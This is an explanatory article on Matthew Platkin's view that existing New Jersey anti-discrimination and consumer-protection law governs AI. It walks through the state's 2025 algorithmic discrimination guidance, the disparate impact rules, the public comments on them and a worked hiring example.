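# Matthew Platkin on AI, civil rights law and state attorneys general as regulators

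## Who is Matthew Platkin, and what could the office do about AI?

Matthew J. Platkin was attorney general of New Jersey from 14 February 2022 to 20 January 2026, under Governor Phil Murphy, a Democrat. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies on behalf of the state and its residents. Since February 2026 Platkin has run Platkin LLP, a law firm in Newark that takes on technology companies and gun makers, among others. Both in office and since, he has argued that much of the law needed to govern artificial intelligence already exists, in statutes against discrimination, deception and unsafe products, and that states and courts should enforce it when the federal government does not.

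Platkin came to the post through policy work. After attending Stanford Law School and working at the New York firm Debevoise & Plimpton, he joined an organisation Murphy had set up before running for governor, then became the campaign's policy director. Murphy won in 2017 and made Platkin, then 31, chief counsel, the lawyer who advises the governor and handles legislation. Platkin gave this account in *The Very Model Of A Modern Attorney General*, a podcast interview with David Lat recorded on 24 February 2026.

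As attorney general, Platkin spent much of his time on matters unrelated to technology, such as gun violence, police conduct, pollution, political corruption, and many lawsuits against the Trump administration. But his office also had a large technology docket. New Jersey helped lead the states' suits against Meta and TikTok over harm to children, took a leading part in an antitrust case against Apple, and was the first state to sue Discord, a chat platform popular with teenagers. Brian Lehrer, introducing the WNYC exit interview *NJ's Outgoing AG Reflects on Achievements and Challenges*, recalled that Republicans had tried to impeach Platkin and that some Democrats had accused him of using the office against political allies.

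Platkin's new firm opened on 12 February 2026 with three other lawyers who had worked for him in government (Bloomberg Law, *Former NJ Top Cop Matthew Platkin Launches New Law Firm*, 2026). One of them, Aaron Haier, had overseen the office's consumer cases, including those against technology companies. Within a month the firm had joined the wave of lawsuits against OpenAI.

### What a state attorney general can do

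Voters elect the attorney general in most states, but in New Jersey the governor appoints one and the state Senate confirms the choice. Only impeachment can then remove the attorney general before the governor's term ends, which leaves a good deal of room to act independently of the governor. In 2024, for example, Platkin declined to defend the state's ballot design, which favoured candidates with party backing. Andy Kim had challenged the design while running for the US Senate against the governor's wife.

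The office is also very big. Lyndsay Ruotolo, Platkin's first assistant, described a department of 8,000 employees in 24 divisions and offices on Regulatory Oversight, a podcast for lawyers who deal with regulators (*The Garden State's AG Blueprint*, 2025). The department includes the state police and the regulators of casinos and horse racing. Most of what it can do about AI is on the civil side. Its lawyers there represent every state agency, and Platkin told Lat that no other office could sue on the state's behalf.

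A civil investigation often begins with an administrative subpoena, a demand for documents that staff can send without a judge's approval. In one of Platkin's best-known cases, if the recipient refused to comply with the subpoena, the office had to ask a court to order compliance. If the evidence is strong enough, the attorney general can sue for money and for an injunction, a court order that makes the company change what it does. Many such cases end in a settlement that includes some money and some changes to the company's conduct. States often sue together, which spreads the cost of fighting a very rich opponent.

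States are now suing AI companies. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported in October that Iowa, Arizona, Montana and five other states had sued the company, alleging that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations. The suits came after Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, so they are a serious threat.

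An attorney general cannot pass statutes, but the office can publish guidance for companies on how it interprets existing law and what it might sue over. A judge can still interpret the law differently. The office can also write formal rules if the legislature has given one of the office's agencies the power to do so, and these carry more weight in court. New Jersey has used both guidance and rules for AI.

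It did so through its existing divisions. New York has since created a separate unit. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James set it up in November to enforce the state's AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy. A separate unit makes sense where a state has AI statutes to enforce, but Platkin started from older statutes, and the people who knew them worked in the Division on Civil Rights and the Division of Consumer Affairs.

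### Discrimination, deception and the federal shadow

The Division on Civil Rights enforces the Law Against Discrimination (LAD), New Jersey's 1945 civil rights statute. The LAD covers employment, housing, credit, contracting and "public accommodations", which are places open to everyone, such as shops and restaurants. A café that turns away a customer because of her religion violates the LAD. People who think they have suffered discrimination can file a complaint with the division. The division can also act against a business and write rules under the statute.

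Three kinds of discrimination matter for software. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a landlord tells Black applicants that a flat has gone and then shows it to white ones. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the intent. For example, a warehouse that hires only people over six feet tall will turn away far more women than men. The employer may still have a defence if the policy serves a real need. The third is failure to accommodate a disability, as when a company gives every applicant the same five-minute typing test and refuses extra time to one with severe arthritis.

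Disparate impact attracts most of the argument about AI in civil rights law because a law that required proof of intent would be hard to enforce against employers who discriminate unintentionally. Few employers would tell a hiring program to reject women, but many more might buy one that rejects women at a higher rate for reasons that neither the buyer nor the seller has looked into.

In January 2025 the division applied all three ideas to automated decision-making tools, software that makes decisions about people or helps a person make them. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Platkin and Division on Civil Rights Announce New Guidance* (2025) also announced the launch of a Civil Rights Innovation Lab, through which the division hoped to use AI itself. The division had already asked for information about tools that could find discriminatory job and housing advertisements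 online. The office was therefore a prospective customer for this technology as well as its regulator, which makes it somewhat harder to describe Platkin as an opponent of AI in general.

The Division of Consumer Affairs deals with deception and unfair business practices. The legal question here is whether a company misled its customers, for example by selling an untested child's car seat as crash-tested, not whether its product treats one group worse than another. The case against Discord was of this type. Platkin told WNYC that Discord had assured parents and children that its platform was safe when it knew otherwise. He said AI companies were increasingly doing the same, and called this "textbook consumer fraud". That is an allegation by the lawyer who brought the case, and a court would need evidence of what each company knew and what it told the public.

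Both divisions' work can apply to the same product. Before the 2025 guidance, they jointly launched an initiative on discrimination in home appraisals, including those by automated valuation models, which are programs that estimate a house's value. An owner in a mainly Black neighbourhood who gets a low figure from such a program may have a civil rights complaint. If the firm behind the program advertised it as free of bias, there could also be a consumer complaint.

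Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, limits all of this state power. If a state required warning labels on energy drinks and Congress then reserved the labelling of drinks to the federal government, the state's requirement would lose its force. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, reported that an attempt to restrict state regulation of AI had failed in the Senate in July 2025, and expected the idea to return in a new form. It did, and for the rest of his term Platkin was arguing about who should be allowed to regulate AI as well as how.

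### Which words are Platkin's own

Many documents that carry an attorney general's name were written by other people. When Lat raised a disputed subpoena to a pregnancy centre, Platkin replied that career staff in the Division of Consumer Affairs write such demands. He later said that he had probably done more first-draft writing in the month since leaving office than in four years as attorney general. Anyone who wants to know what Platkin thinks about AI therefore has to separate his own statements from documents his staff wrote.

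Interviews are the best evidence of Platkin's views on AI. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) is the fullest. In it he discusses product safety, courts and the lack of regulation at length, and insists that the legal theories in these cases "are not novel". By then he was representing a plaintiff suing OpenAI and building a law firm, so he had a stake in that argument. The WNYC remark is much shorter, but he made it while still in office, in answer to a question about social media, which suggests that he was already convinced the AI and social media industries were linked.

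The Lat interview runs almost 44 minutes and contains no argument about how to regulate AI. When asked why he had founded the firm, Platkin first mentioned cases against the gun industry, then corruption, then consumer cases "including against the tech industry". AI is one of his subjects, and perhaps a growing one, but not everything in his career led up to it.

Two other interviews come with summaries by their publishers and deserve more caution. In Bloomberg Intelligence's *NJ AG Platkin on AI, CFPB, Kalshi, Trump*, a podcast from his time in office, Platkin discusses the importance of state AI laws and why federal preemption was unlikely, according to its description. RegulatingAI's *State vs Big Tech* (2026), a press release for another podcast, attributes much bolder positions to him, including support for repealing or heavily reforming Section 230, the federal provision that shields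 online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The release is nearly all paraphrase, and it calls Platkin the attorney general four months after he had left, so either the conversation was old or the publisher got his title wrong.

Press statements are less direct evidence of Platkin's own views, since officials approve such quotations but often do not draft them. In his statement on the January 2025 guidance, Platkin promised to "support responsible innovation" and praised technology's potential. In the Redmond interview, he said that some of the largest technology companies "have acted with impunity". The two are compatible, and he told Redmond that he was both excited and deeply concerned about AI. But his change of job probably explains some of the difference in tone.

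Emily Armbruster and Kaley Lentini of the Division on Civil Rights wrote the 2025 guidance under the supervision of a colleague there, Trish Perlmutter, and the announcement names all three. Platkin published it jointly with the division and stood behind it, so it is good evidence of the policy he adopted but weak evidence of how he would make the argument himself. The guidance also belongs to the office, which passed in January 2026 to Jennifer Davenport, who was chosen by Murphy's successor, Mikie Sherrill, so nothing Platkin has said since then binds New Jersey.

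Letters signed with other attorneys general are the least personal, because dozens of officials from both parties have to accept the same text. Platkin's part in them varied. RegulatingAI credited him with leading the 36 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in November 2025 to defend state AI laws. But Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) named New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire as the leaders, and Mercer Times' *Attorneys general urge Congress not to restrict state authority over artificial intelligence* said Platkin joined the group. The letter that 42 attorneys general sent to 13 companies about their chatbots two weeks later was closer to his own work, because the Hartford Business Journal listed him as one of its four leaders, with colleagues from Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Massachusetts.

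The main entries in the record, in order of date, are these:

| Date | Statement or document | How directly it speaks for Platkin | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Division on Civil Rights proposes rules on disparate impact that cover automated tools in employment | Office document | New Jersey Office of the Attorney General |
| 9 January 2025 | Guidance on algorithmic discrimination and launch of the Innovation Lab | Office document by named staff, with a press statement by Platkin | New Jersey Office of the Attorney General |
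| 25 November 2025 | Letter to Congress against blocking state AI laws | Joint letter that Platkin signed, with a press statement | Mercer Times |
| 9 December 2025 | Letter to 13 companies about harmful chatbot behaviour | Joint letter that Platkin helped to lead | Hartford Business Journal |
| January 2026 | Exit interview comparing AI companies with social media companies | Own words, in office | WNYC |
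| 5 March 2026 | Lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged psychiatric harm | Court filing for a client | Redmond |
| 20 April 2026 | Interview on AI, product safety and the courts | Own words, as a private lawyer | Redmond |
| 26 May 2026 | Summary of a podcast on state power, Section 230 and liability | Mostly the publisher's paraphrase | RegulatingAI |

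## How does a 1945 discrimination law apply to an algorithm?

New Jersey passed the LAD in 1945, when people made hiring and housing decisions, but the law forbids discrimination in those decisions however a company makes them. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights therefore takes the position that the LAD covers discrimination by software in the same way as discrimination by a human manager. It set out this position in *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination*, which Platkin's office published on 9 January 2025.

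The LAD also covers unintentional discrimination. Here the division relied on a 1993 sexual harassment case against Toys 'R' Us, in which the state's Supreme Court held that the LAD is not "a fault- or intent-based statute".

The guidance created no new duties, and the division said that it would enforce only the LAD itself.

In his statement that day, Platkin said that innovation could "revolutionize key industries", but that it was critically important to consider the needs of the state's diverse communities. He said his office would make sure that people and companies did not use new technology to "discriminate against and exclude our state's residents". According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, Governor Murphy's task force on AI had recommended publishing guidance.

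The division launched the Civil Rights Innovation Lab on the same day to work with outside experts on AI tools that could process complaints faster, make the division's services more accessible and teach people about their rights. It also promised protocols for using such tools responsibly.

### How bias gets into a tool

The guidance applies to any technology that automates all or part of a human decision, from generative AI to a simple decision tree. The division cited a Rutgers University survey in which 63% of New Jersey employers used at least one AI-enabled tool to recruit or hire, and 47% agreed that these tools might lead to unfair outcomes.

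Bias can enter a tool when its developer chooses what it will predict. The US tax authority, for example, once used a program to choose whom to audit by predicting how likely a person was to have misreported their taxes. The program picked out a disproportionate number of Black and lower-income people. When the authority switched to predicting how much tax a person had underreported, the program picked out more higher-income and more non-Black people.

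A hospital tool that researchers studied in 2019 had a similar flaw. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost over the next year and used that to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients with serious needs had spent less than white ones because they had worse access to care, so the tool underestimated their risk. The data did not explicitly include race, so deleting a "race" column would not have fixed the flaw.

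Some design choices are deliberate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000.

Training is another source of bias. Many tools learn from past data, which may contain errors, leave some groups out or reflect old discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid built a facial recognition system on low-quality images, and that it disproportionately misidentified Black, Latino, Asian and female customers as likely criminals. The commission barred Rite Aid from continuing to use the system.

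Problems can also appear once a tool is in use. The division described a simulation of PredPol, a program that told police where to patrol. The researchers assumed that officers would find more crime wherever the program sent them, and that the police would add those crimes to its data. In the simulation, the program then sent more officers to the same neighbourhoods. Because the result depended on those assumptions, the simulation is better evidence that this feedback loop can happen than of how often it does.

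The division also gave examples of tools that reduce discrimination. Researchers at the University of Bath found that a car lender's tool for setting sales commissions could be modified to prevent gender discrimination while increasing profits. None of the division's examples, good or bad, came from a ruling under the LAD.

### What counts as a violation

A landlord commits disparate treatment by running a screening program only on Black applicants, or by using one designed to exclude tenants who pay with housing vouchers, because New Jersey prohibits discrimination based on lawful sources of income. A program can also discriminate through a proxy, which is information so closely tied to a protected characteristic that it can stand in for it. The division's example is a landlord who wants immigrant tenants because he thinks they will complain less about the property's condition. He selects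 applicants who give an individual taxpayer identification number, which only certain immigrants can get, instead of a Social Security number. This is discrimination by national origin even though the program doesn't use applicants' birthplaces.

Disparate impact can occur without such a plan. A company's software for assessing contract bids might screen out a disproportionate number of women-owned businesses. A shop that uses facial recognition to keep out former shoplifters might misidentify customers in religious headwear more often than others.

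Failure to accommodate can happen after hiring as well as before it. Suppose an employer lets a worker take extra breaks because of a disability, but also uses a program that flags unusual breaks. If nobody has entered the arrangement into the program, it may recommend disciplining her. An employer who follows the recommendation may violate the LAD.

Many companies buy these tools from someone else. In the division's view, a company that uses a tool is liable for the discrimination that results, even if it did not build the tool and does not understand how it works. Otherwise an employer could escape the LAD by outsourcing its hiring decisions. The division suggested but did not require precautions such as independent bias audits before and after a tool goes into use, data quality checks, and telling people that the company is using the tool.

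### The rules in force since December 2025

The division turned part of this position into formal rules, which took effect on 15 December 2025, five weeks before Platkin left office. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025), chapter 13:16 of the New Jersey Administrative Code (N.J.A.C.), cover only disparate impact, but they apply to many practices besides the use of software, including dress codes, language rules and criminal record checks.

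Platkin's office presented the rules as a clarification. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *AG Platkin Announces Division on Civil Rights Adopts Landmark Rules* states that they create no additional liability under the LAD. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, largely agrees, but says the rules may signal an enforcement focus on several areas, including AI hiring tools. That seems to me an accurate description of the rules, which have a separate passage on "automated employment decision tools".

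The division defines these as any software, system or process meant to "automate, aid, or replace human decision-making" about employment. The definition includes programs that score or rank people for recruitment, interviews, promotion or pay. A spreadsheet that ranks applicants by a formula would probably qualify, because the definition does not require machine learning. It also covers programs that only help a manager decide.

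One of the division's examples is a computer science company whose staff are mostly white men. If a program looks for applicants who resemble them, it may score a woman lower because her CV lists "women's field hockey" where theirs list "football". It may also score a Black applicant lower for having belonged to a Black student group.

An online form might ask whether applicants can work Monday to Saturday and reject everyone who answers no, including people who observe a Saturday sabbath. A tool that screens people by schedule must give them a way to request an accommodation. This is one of the few specific features the rules require employers to build into the process.

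Under the rules, a tool "may" have a disparate impact if the employer has not adequately tested it and shown that it does not harm a protected group. Failing to test is not a violation in itself, and someone still has to show that the tool harms a protected group disproportionately. The division's example is software that is supposed to detect personality from a person's face during a video interview. If the developer tested it mainly on white people without disabilities, it may misread people with darker skin or people who cannot make certain expressions.

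A person can challenge a practice before it causes harm if the company has approved or announced it and there is evidence that it will "predictably" have a disparate impact. A company that is only discussing whether to buy a tool is safe from such a claim.

The rules also add to the guidance on vendors. If a practice with a disparate impact relies on a vendor's product, the company must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the product complies with the LAD. The division did not define reasonable steps. Asking for test results and checking them against the company's own applicants would be an obvious start. The rules do not present these steps as a defence, so an employer who took them could still lose a case over the tool's results.

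In March 2026 the division published answers to frequently asked questions about the rules. According to *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026), the answers confirm that the LAD applies broadly to how employers select staff, and identify automated tools as a possible source of disparate impact if employers have not tested them adequately. The answers seem to explain the rules more than extend them.

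### Who has to prove what

The person bringing a claim is the complainant, and the company defending it is the respondent. Each must prove its points by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. The evidence has to be empirical. A woman can mention several women she knows who were rejected and several men she knows who were hired, but she also needs something like the selection rates for each sex.

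| Point at issue | Employment, public accommodations and contracting | Housing and housing finance |
|---|---|---|
| Does the practice disproportionately harm a protected group? | Complainant must show that it does | Complainant must show that it does |
| Is it necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest? | Respondent must show that it is | Respondent must show that it is |
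| Is there a less discriminatory alternative? | Complainant must show that there is | Respondent must show that there is not |

Lawyers call the employment version a three-step test because the burden of proof moves from the complainant to the employer and back. The housing version has two steps because the landlord must prove both that the practice is necessary and that there is no alternative.

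In its notice adopting the rules, the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights said that a state appeals court had used the two-step test for housing in 2004 and that the division had followed it since. It added that tenants rarely know what other policies a landlord could have used, and that landlords have lawyers in 90% of eviction cases while fewer than 10% of renters do. It found no similar court decisions or agency practice supporting a two-step test for employment.

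### A worked example

Suppose a phone repair chain uses a program to screen applicants for technician jobs, and the program passes 300 of 500 men (60%) and 210 of 500 women (42%). Women then pass at 70% of the men's rate (42 ÷ 60).

Under a federal rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. To reach 0.80, the program would have had to pass 240 women, 30 more than it did.

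New Jersey set no numerical threshold. The division worried that any fixed number would be read as permitting discrimination below it, so it left the question to the court or other tribunal hearing each case. A single ratio can also mislead. If three of five men and two of five women had passed, the ratio would be only 0.67, but one more successful woman would have closed the gap. With 1,000 applicants, chance is a much less plausible explanation. The gap of 18 percentage points is about 5.7 standard errors, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance, and statisticians usually take notice of anything above two. The complainant would probably get past the first step if the data were reliable and she could show that the program caused the gap.

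The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 and are now abandoning. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the federal government, concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

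Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but the agency does not appear to have issued one by early December. New Jersey's own rules incorporate the 1978 guidelines except where the two conflict, so the four-fifths rule would probably remain available there as a rough check after a federal repeal.

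The repair chain must now show that the program's score is related to doing the job well. A vendor's brochure promising "top talent" would not be enough, but records showing that technicians with high scores made fewer faulty repairs might be. If the chain has no such evidence, it loses, and the complainant doesn't need to suggest an alternative.

Suppose the chain does have the evidence. The complainant then proposes a different program, which scores a short repair exercise and passes 280 men (56%) and 250 women (50%), a ratio of 0.89. Women still pass less often than men, but the gap is six points instead of 18, so the alternative is less discriminatory.

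She must also show that the alternative would serve the same interest, in this case finding people who can repair phones. The division dropped "equally effective" from its draft, explaining that an alternative could be somewhat slower or more expensive. Boudjalis concludes that this standard is easier to meet than the federal one, which generally requires an alternative to be comparable in validity, cost and efficiency. The division says that Title VII does not contain the phrase "equally effective" and that federal courts do not use it consistently.

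It is hard to say how much worse an alternative can be. If the technicians selected by the alternative made 2% more faulty repairs, the complainant would have a good case. If they made twice as many, the chain could reasonably argue that the alternative did not serve the chain's interest. A court would have to decide the cases in between on their facts.

A rejected applicant would also have difficulty finding an alternative, because she has neither the chain's data nor another program to run on it. She could ask for the data during a lawsuit, but would probably need an expert to analyse it. The attorney general and the director of the division can also bring these cases, and they have more money and staff.

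If a landlord used a program with the same pass rates to choose tenants, the landlord would have to show that no alternative existed, rather than the applicant having to find one. That would be difficult for a landlord who had never looked. So if the repair chain and the landlord both justified their programs but nobody offered evidence about alternatives, the repair chain would win and the landlord would lose.

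## What did business groups and advocates object to?

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights proposed its disparate impact rules in June 2024 and received comments from about 50 people and organisations. In November 2024 it proposed two changes, which drew comments from 16 people and organisations, most of them business groups that had already commented on the draft. When it adopted the rules in November 2025, it published a summary of all these comments in 54 numbered entries, with a reply to each.

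The replies came from the division, not from Platkin, whose own statements were much more general. When the division proposed the rules, the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General quoted him as saying that a policy "doesn't need malicious intent to have a harmful impact". When the division adopted them, he talked about the Trump administration's attempts to end disparate impact protections and did not address the comments.

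These are the main differences between the draft and the final text:

| Draft, June 2024 | Final rules | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|
| A less discriminatory alternative had to be "equally effective" | It only has to serve the same interest | ACLU of New Jersey; State Bar Association |
| An example implied that an employer who took "reasonable steps" to check a vendor's algorithm might escape liability | No example, but the duty to take reasonable steps remains | ACLU of New Jersey; State Bar Association |
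| Three definitions covered insurance or insurers | No reference to insurance | Insurers, who wanted an explicit exemption |
| A "complainant" was someone who filed a "verified" complaint, the kind the division requires | Anyone who files a complaint, including in court | Jonathan Nirenberg, an employment lawyer |
| A list of officials and aggrieved people who could bring a case | The list adds any organisation that the LAD or the division's procedures authorise | SPAN, a parents' advocacy group |

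Of these changes, only the one on insurance was something business groups had asked for.

### Hiring tools, credit scores and proving a negative

The New Jersey Business and Industry Association objected to the list of hiring practices that might have a disparate impact. The list includes automated tools, word-of-mouth recruiting, and requirements about language, dress and driving licences. The association and a securities industry group argued that these practices are common and efficient, that they benefit underserved communities, and that listing them would hurt small businesses and lead to more lawsuits. The association also thought it was inconsistent to warn employers about both word-of-mouth recruiting and software.

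The division kept every example, replying that the rules ban none of these practices and that an employer can still justify using them. It predicted fewer lawsuits, because companies would review and fix their practices. That may be true of careful companies, but an official list of suspect practices also helps claimants' lawyers find practices to challenge. The reply gives no figures on either effect.

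The New Jersey Apartment Association made a similar argument about programs that automatically reject tenants with low credit scores. It called these programs neutral and said that assessing applicants individually would cause delays and raise rents. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights answered that a neutral policy can still have a disparate impact. When it proposed the rules, the division had cited a median credit score of 615 in mainly white areas of Newark and 567 in mainly Black and Hispanic areas. A cut-off of 600, the division's example when it announced the final rules, falls between the two. The final rules still cover credit scores, though landlords can still consider them.

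Bankers and insurers objected most to the two-step test for housing and home loans, which requires the company to show that a less discriminatory alternative does not exist. They said this meant proving a negative, and that some companies do not collect the data they would need. For example, a lender might test four other scoring models and find that none of them predicts default well while rejecting fewer Black applicants, but a borrower could still argue that the lender should have tried a fifth.

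The New Jersey Bankers Association asked the division to require only a search for alternatives. The lender in this example would have met that requirement, and could have known in advance that it had. The division refused, so a company can present its search as evidence but must still prove that no alternative exists. The bankers' version would have been easier to comply with, but a borrower would have lost whenever the lender had looked for a better model and missed it.

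The apartment association also argued that the two-step test had a faulty legal basis, because the 2004 state court decision behind it relied on a federal decision that was no longer good law. The division kept the test, answering that a federal court interpreting federal law cannot overturn a New Jersey court's reading of a New Jersey statute.

Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm writing for lenders, thought the rules would not significantly affect lenders overall, because New Jersey courts had applied disparate impact for at least 20 years. But it said some provisions might cause problems, including those on burdens of proof, third parties and AI.

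The New Jersey Civil Justice Institute, which lobbies on civil litigation, argued that only courts can set burdens of proof, and it expected legal challenges on this ground. The division replied that the legislature had given it broad power to write rules under the LAD. It added that courts had cited with approval its disability rules, which make an employer prove that an accommodation would cause undue hardship. The final rules kept the burdens of proof.

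Insurers had more success with their objections. Seven companies and trade groups argued that the LAD does not cover them and that the state's Department of Banking and Insurance already regulates their business. Legal Services of New Jersey wanted the rules to state clearly that they applied to insurance. The division deleted the three definitions and said that this neither extended nor limited the LAD. The draft had expressly covered homeowner's insurance. Without that language, a homeowner who suspects that an insurer's pricing program discriminates has less to rely on, but the insurer has no written exemption.

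### The fight over "equally effective"

The ACLU of New Jersey feared that companies would use the words "equally effective" to reject any alternative that took a little more work, such as assessing applicants individually. The New Jersey State Bar Association (2024) asked the division to clarify the phrase or remove it. The association has members on both sides of these cases and took no position on the rules overall.

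The US and New Jersey Chambers of Commerce objected when New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights proposed removing the requirement that an alternative work as well as the original practice. In a joint comment with the Civil Justice Institute, they said that federal employment law includes this requirement. Without it, they argued, a company could justify its practice and still have to adopt a less effective one.

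Commenters cited *Wards Cove*, a US Supreme Court decision of 5 June 1989 that used the exact phrase. The division pointed out that Congress later told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision.

That answers the objection based on *Wards Cove*, but business groups also cited other cases. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey described an alternative that would serve the employer's goals "as well as the challenged policy". The division quoted this and said it was consistent with its own position, partly because the court had not used the words "equally effective". That argument is not very convincing, since "as well as" means much the same thing. The division's stronger argument was that New Jersey may protect people more than federal law does.

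The chambers also predicted that companies would try to avoid lawsuits by making their numbers match across racial groups, which would mean treating people differently by race. They cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious college admissions. The division replied that the decision did not address state discrimination law, and that the rules create no defence for intentional discrimination.

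How serious this danger is depends on what a company changes. A phone repair chain that replaces its screening program with a short repair exercise treats every applicant alike, even if more women then pass. If it keeps the old program and adds points to women's scores, it treats applicants differently by sex. A nervous employer might well be tempted by the second option because it is cheaper, but the LAD already prohibits such disparate treatment.

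### What advocates wanted added

The ACLU of New Jersey and Public Justice, a legal advocacy group, supported the rules but wanted broader coverage of automated tools. The draft had specific provisions on them only for employment, and the groups asked for provisions, or at least guidance, for every field under the LAD. The division replied that the general rules already apply to automated tools in every field, and pointed to its January 2025 guidance. It added no new provisions, so a bank or a shop has to apply the general rules without the worked examples that employers have.

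The ACLU of New Jersey also wanted the two-step test in every field, especially in cases about automated tools. As Mayer Brown (2026) noted, the division had defended the test for housing partly because claimants lack insight into lenders' standards and their growing use of automated tools. It also quoted a court's view that burdens belong with "the party with greater expertise and access to relevant information". The ACLU's argument was strong because these reasons apply to hiring software too, since rejected job applicants also lack insight into the employer's program.

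The division refused to place a new burden on employers, citing a lack of precedent outside housing. Doing so would have broken its promise to codify existing law. Job applicants therefore still had to meet the harder test.

Advocates did win a change to the draft's language on vendors. In one example, the draft said that using a technology company's algorithm would not shield an employer from liability "unless the employer took reasonable steps" to check it. The ACLU of New Jersey thought this could create a safe harbour, protecting any employer who had vetted the vendor from liability. The State Bar Association asked what steps would be reasonable, and whether an employer who took them could still be liable. The division said it had never intended to create a defence and deleted the example.

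The division said that reasonable steps are "not a complete defense" if discrimination results anyway. The word "complete" suggests that a court could still give a careful employer some credit, perhaps when deciding on a remedy. The division promised more guidance on what steps are reasonable. According to Boudjalis's summary of its later FAQ, employers are responsible for a vendor's tool no matter who developed it.

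### Did the rules create new liability?

The division said throughout that the rules did not create new duties. When bankers complained that it had overlooked the cost to small businesses, it likewise argued that the rules could not make it more expensive to meet duties companies already had.

The division is right that disparate impact claims and the housing test existed before the rules, but its account of "equally effective" is harder to defend. In June 2024 it said that a standard containing the phrase mirrored state and federal case law, and it read the 2004 housing decision as requiring a company to rule out an "equally effective" alternative. Five months later, in a New Jersey Register notice (2024), it quoted the same decision to show that New Jersey courts did not use the phrase.

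The second reading is better because the passage it quoted does not contain those words. But companies had good reason to be unsure of the standard if the agency that enforces the LAD could describe it in two ways within six months. The final rules resolved that uncertainty in favour of complainants.

The notice also conceded that the change would have "a modest impact on the scope of liability". In its reply to the chambers and the apartment association, the division called any extra burden on housing companies "minimal". These remarks partly compare the final rules with the draft, so they are not an admission that the rules went beyond earlier law. However, they fit poorly with the claim that the rules create no additional liability.

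The duty to check vendors is another doubtful case. The division called it an "affirmative requirement" but cited no earlier LAD decision imposing it. The duty applies only when a practice already has a disparate impact, so it probably adds little to a company's liability. But it requires companies to do something the statute had not spelled out.

The division also noted that courts must give its interpretation of the LAD "great weight". A rule presented as a clarification can therefore decide a case where the law was unsettled. It would have been more accurate to say that the rule created little new liability than to say it created none.

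### Can people challenge a tool they don't know about?

A rejected applicant may not know that a program scored her, let alone how it scored everyone else. The ACLU of New Jersey said people need to know when and how companies use these tools to be able to bring a claim or request an accommodation. It asked the division to explore ways to compel companies to disclose this.

The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights replied that rules about disparate impact in general were not the right place for notice requirements. Yet in its *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), the division had called it "critical" that all New Jerseyans understand how algorithmic tools are used.

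The lack of notice matters because a complainant has to identify the practice that causes the harm. The division told commenters that a statistical disparity alone would not be enough. Suppose a 58-year-old man notices that a warehouse hires hardly anyone over 50, and he blames its interviews. If a program had rejected most older applicants before the interviews began, his complaint would name the wrong practice. He could ask for the company's records during a lawsuit, but he would first need a plausible claim.

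The records also may not exist. SPAN asked the division to make places of public accommodation keep relevant records for at least two years. The division declined, saying that the rules did not require employers, landlords or lenders to keep records either.

The attorney general's office is in a better position because it can demand documents before it sues. Advocacy groups with authority to file could also help. For example, a group might send an employer many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex and compare the results. That would show whether the screening stage treats women worse, even if the group did not know which program the employer used.

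The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights pursued other kinds of LAD case while Platkin was in office. It found probable cause against Highland Living, the owner of an apartment complex, over minimum-income requirements that allegedly discriminated against people receiving government assistance. Orrick's *New Jersey Division on Civil Rights finds probable cause in discrimination* (2025) describes another such finding, against a lending company and two individuals, over alleged discrimination by race and national origin. A finding of probable cause allows a case to continue but does not decide it. A search for LAD complaints, findings or settlements about an automated tool through late 2026 found none.

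New Jersey legislators have since proposed making companies produce some of the missing evidence. *NJ S4279*, introduced in the 2026–2027 session, would require companies that use automated decision systems to assess them for disparate impact at least every two years and keep a record of the results. A complainant's lawyer could then ask for an existing assessment instead of paying an expert to produce one.

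## Why does Platkin want states and courts to act on AI?

Platkin's argument starts from every company's duties not to sell unsafe products and not to lie about their safety. In his April 2026 interview with Redmond, he called these "basic things" and said technology companies were "essentially arguing that no, that doesn't apply to them". The first duty comes from product liability law, which lets people sue the maker of a defective product that injures them. The second comes from consumer protection law, which attorneys general can also enforce.

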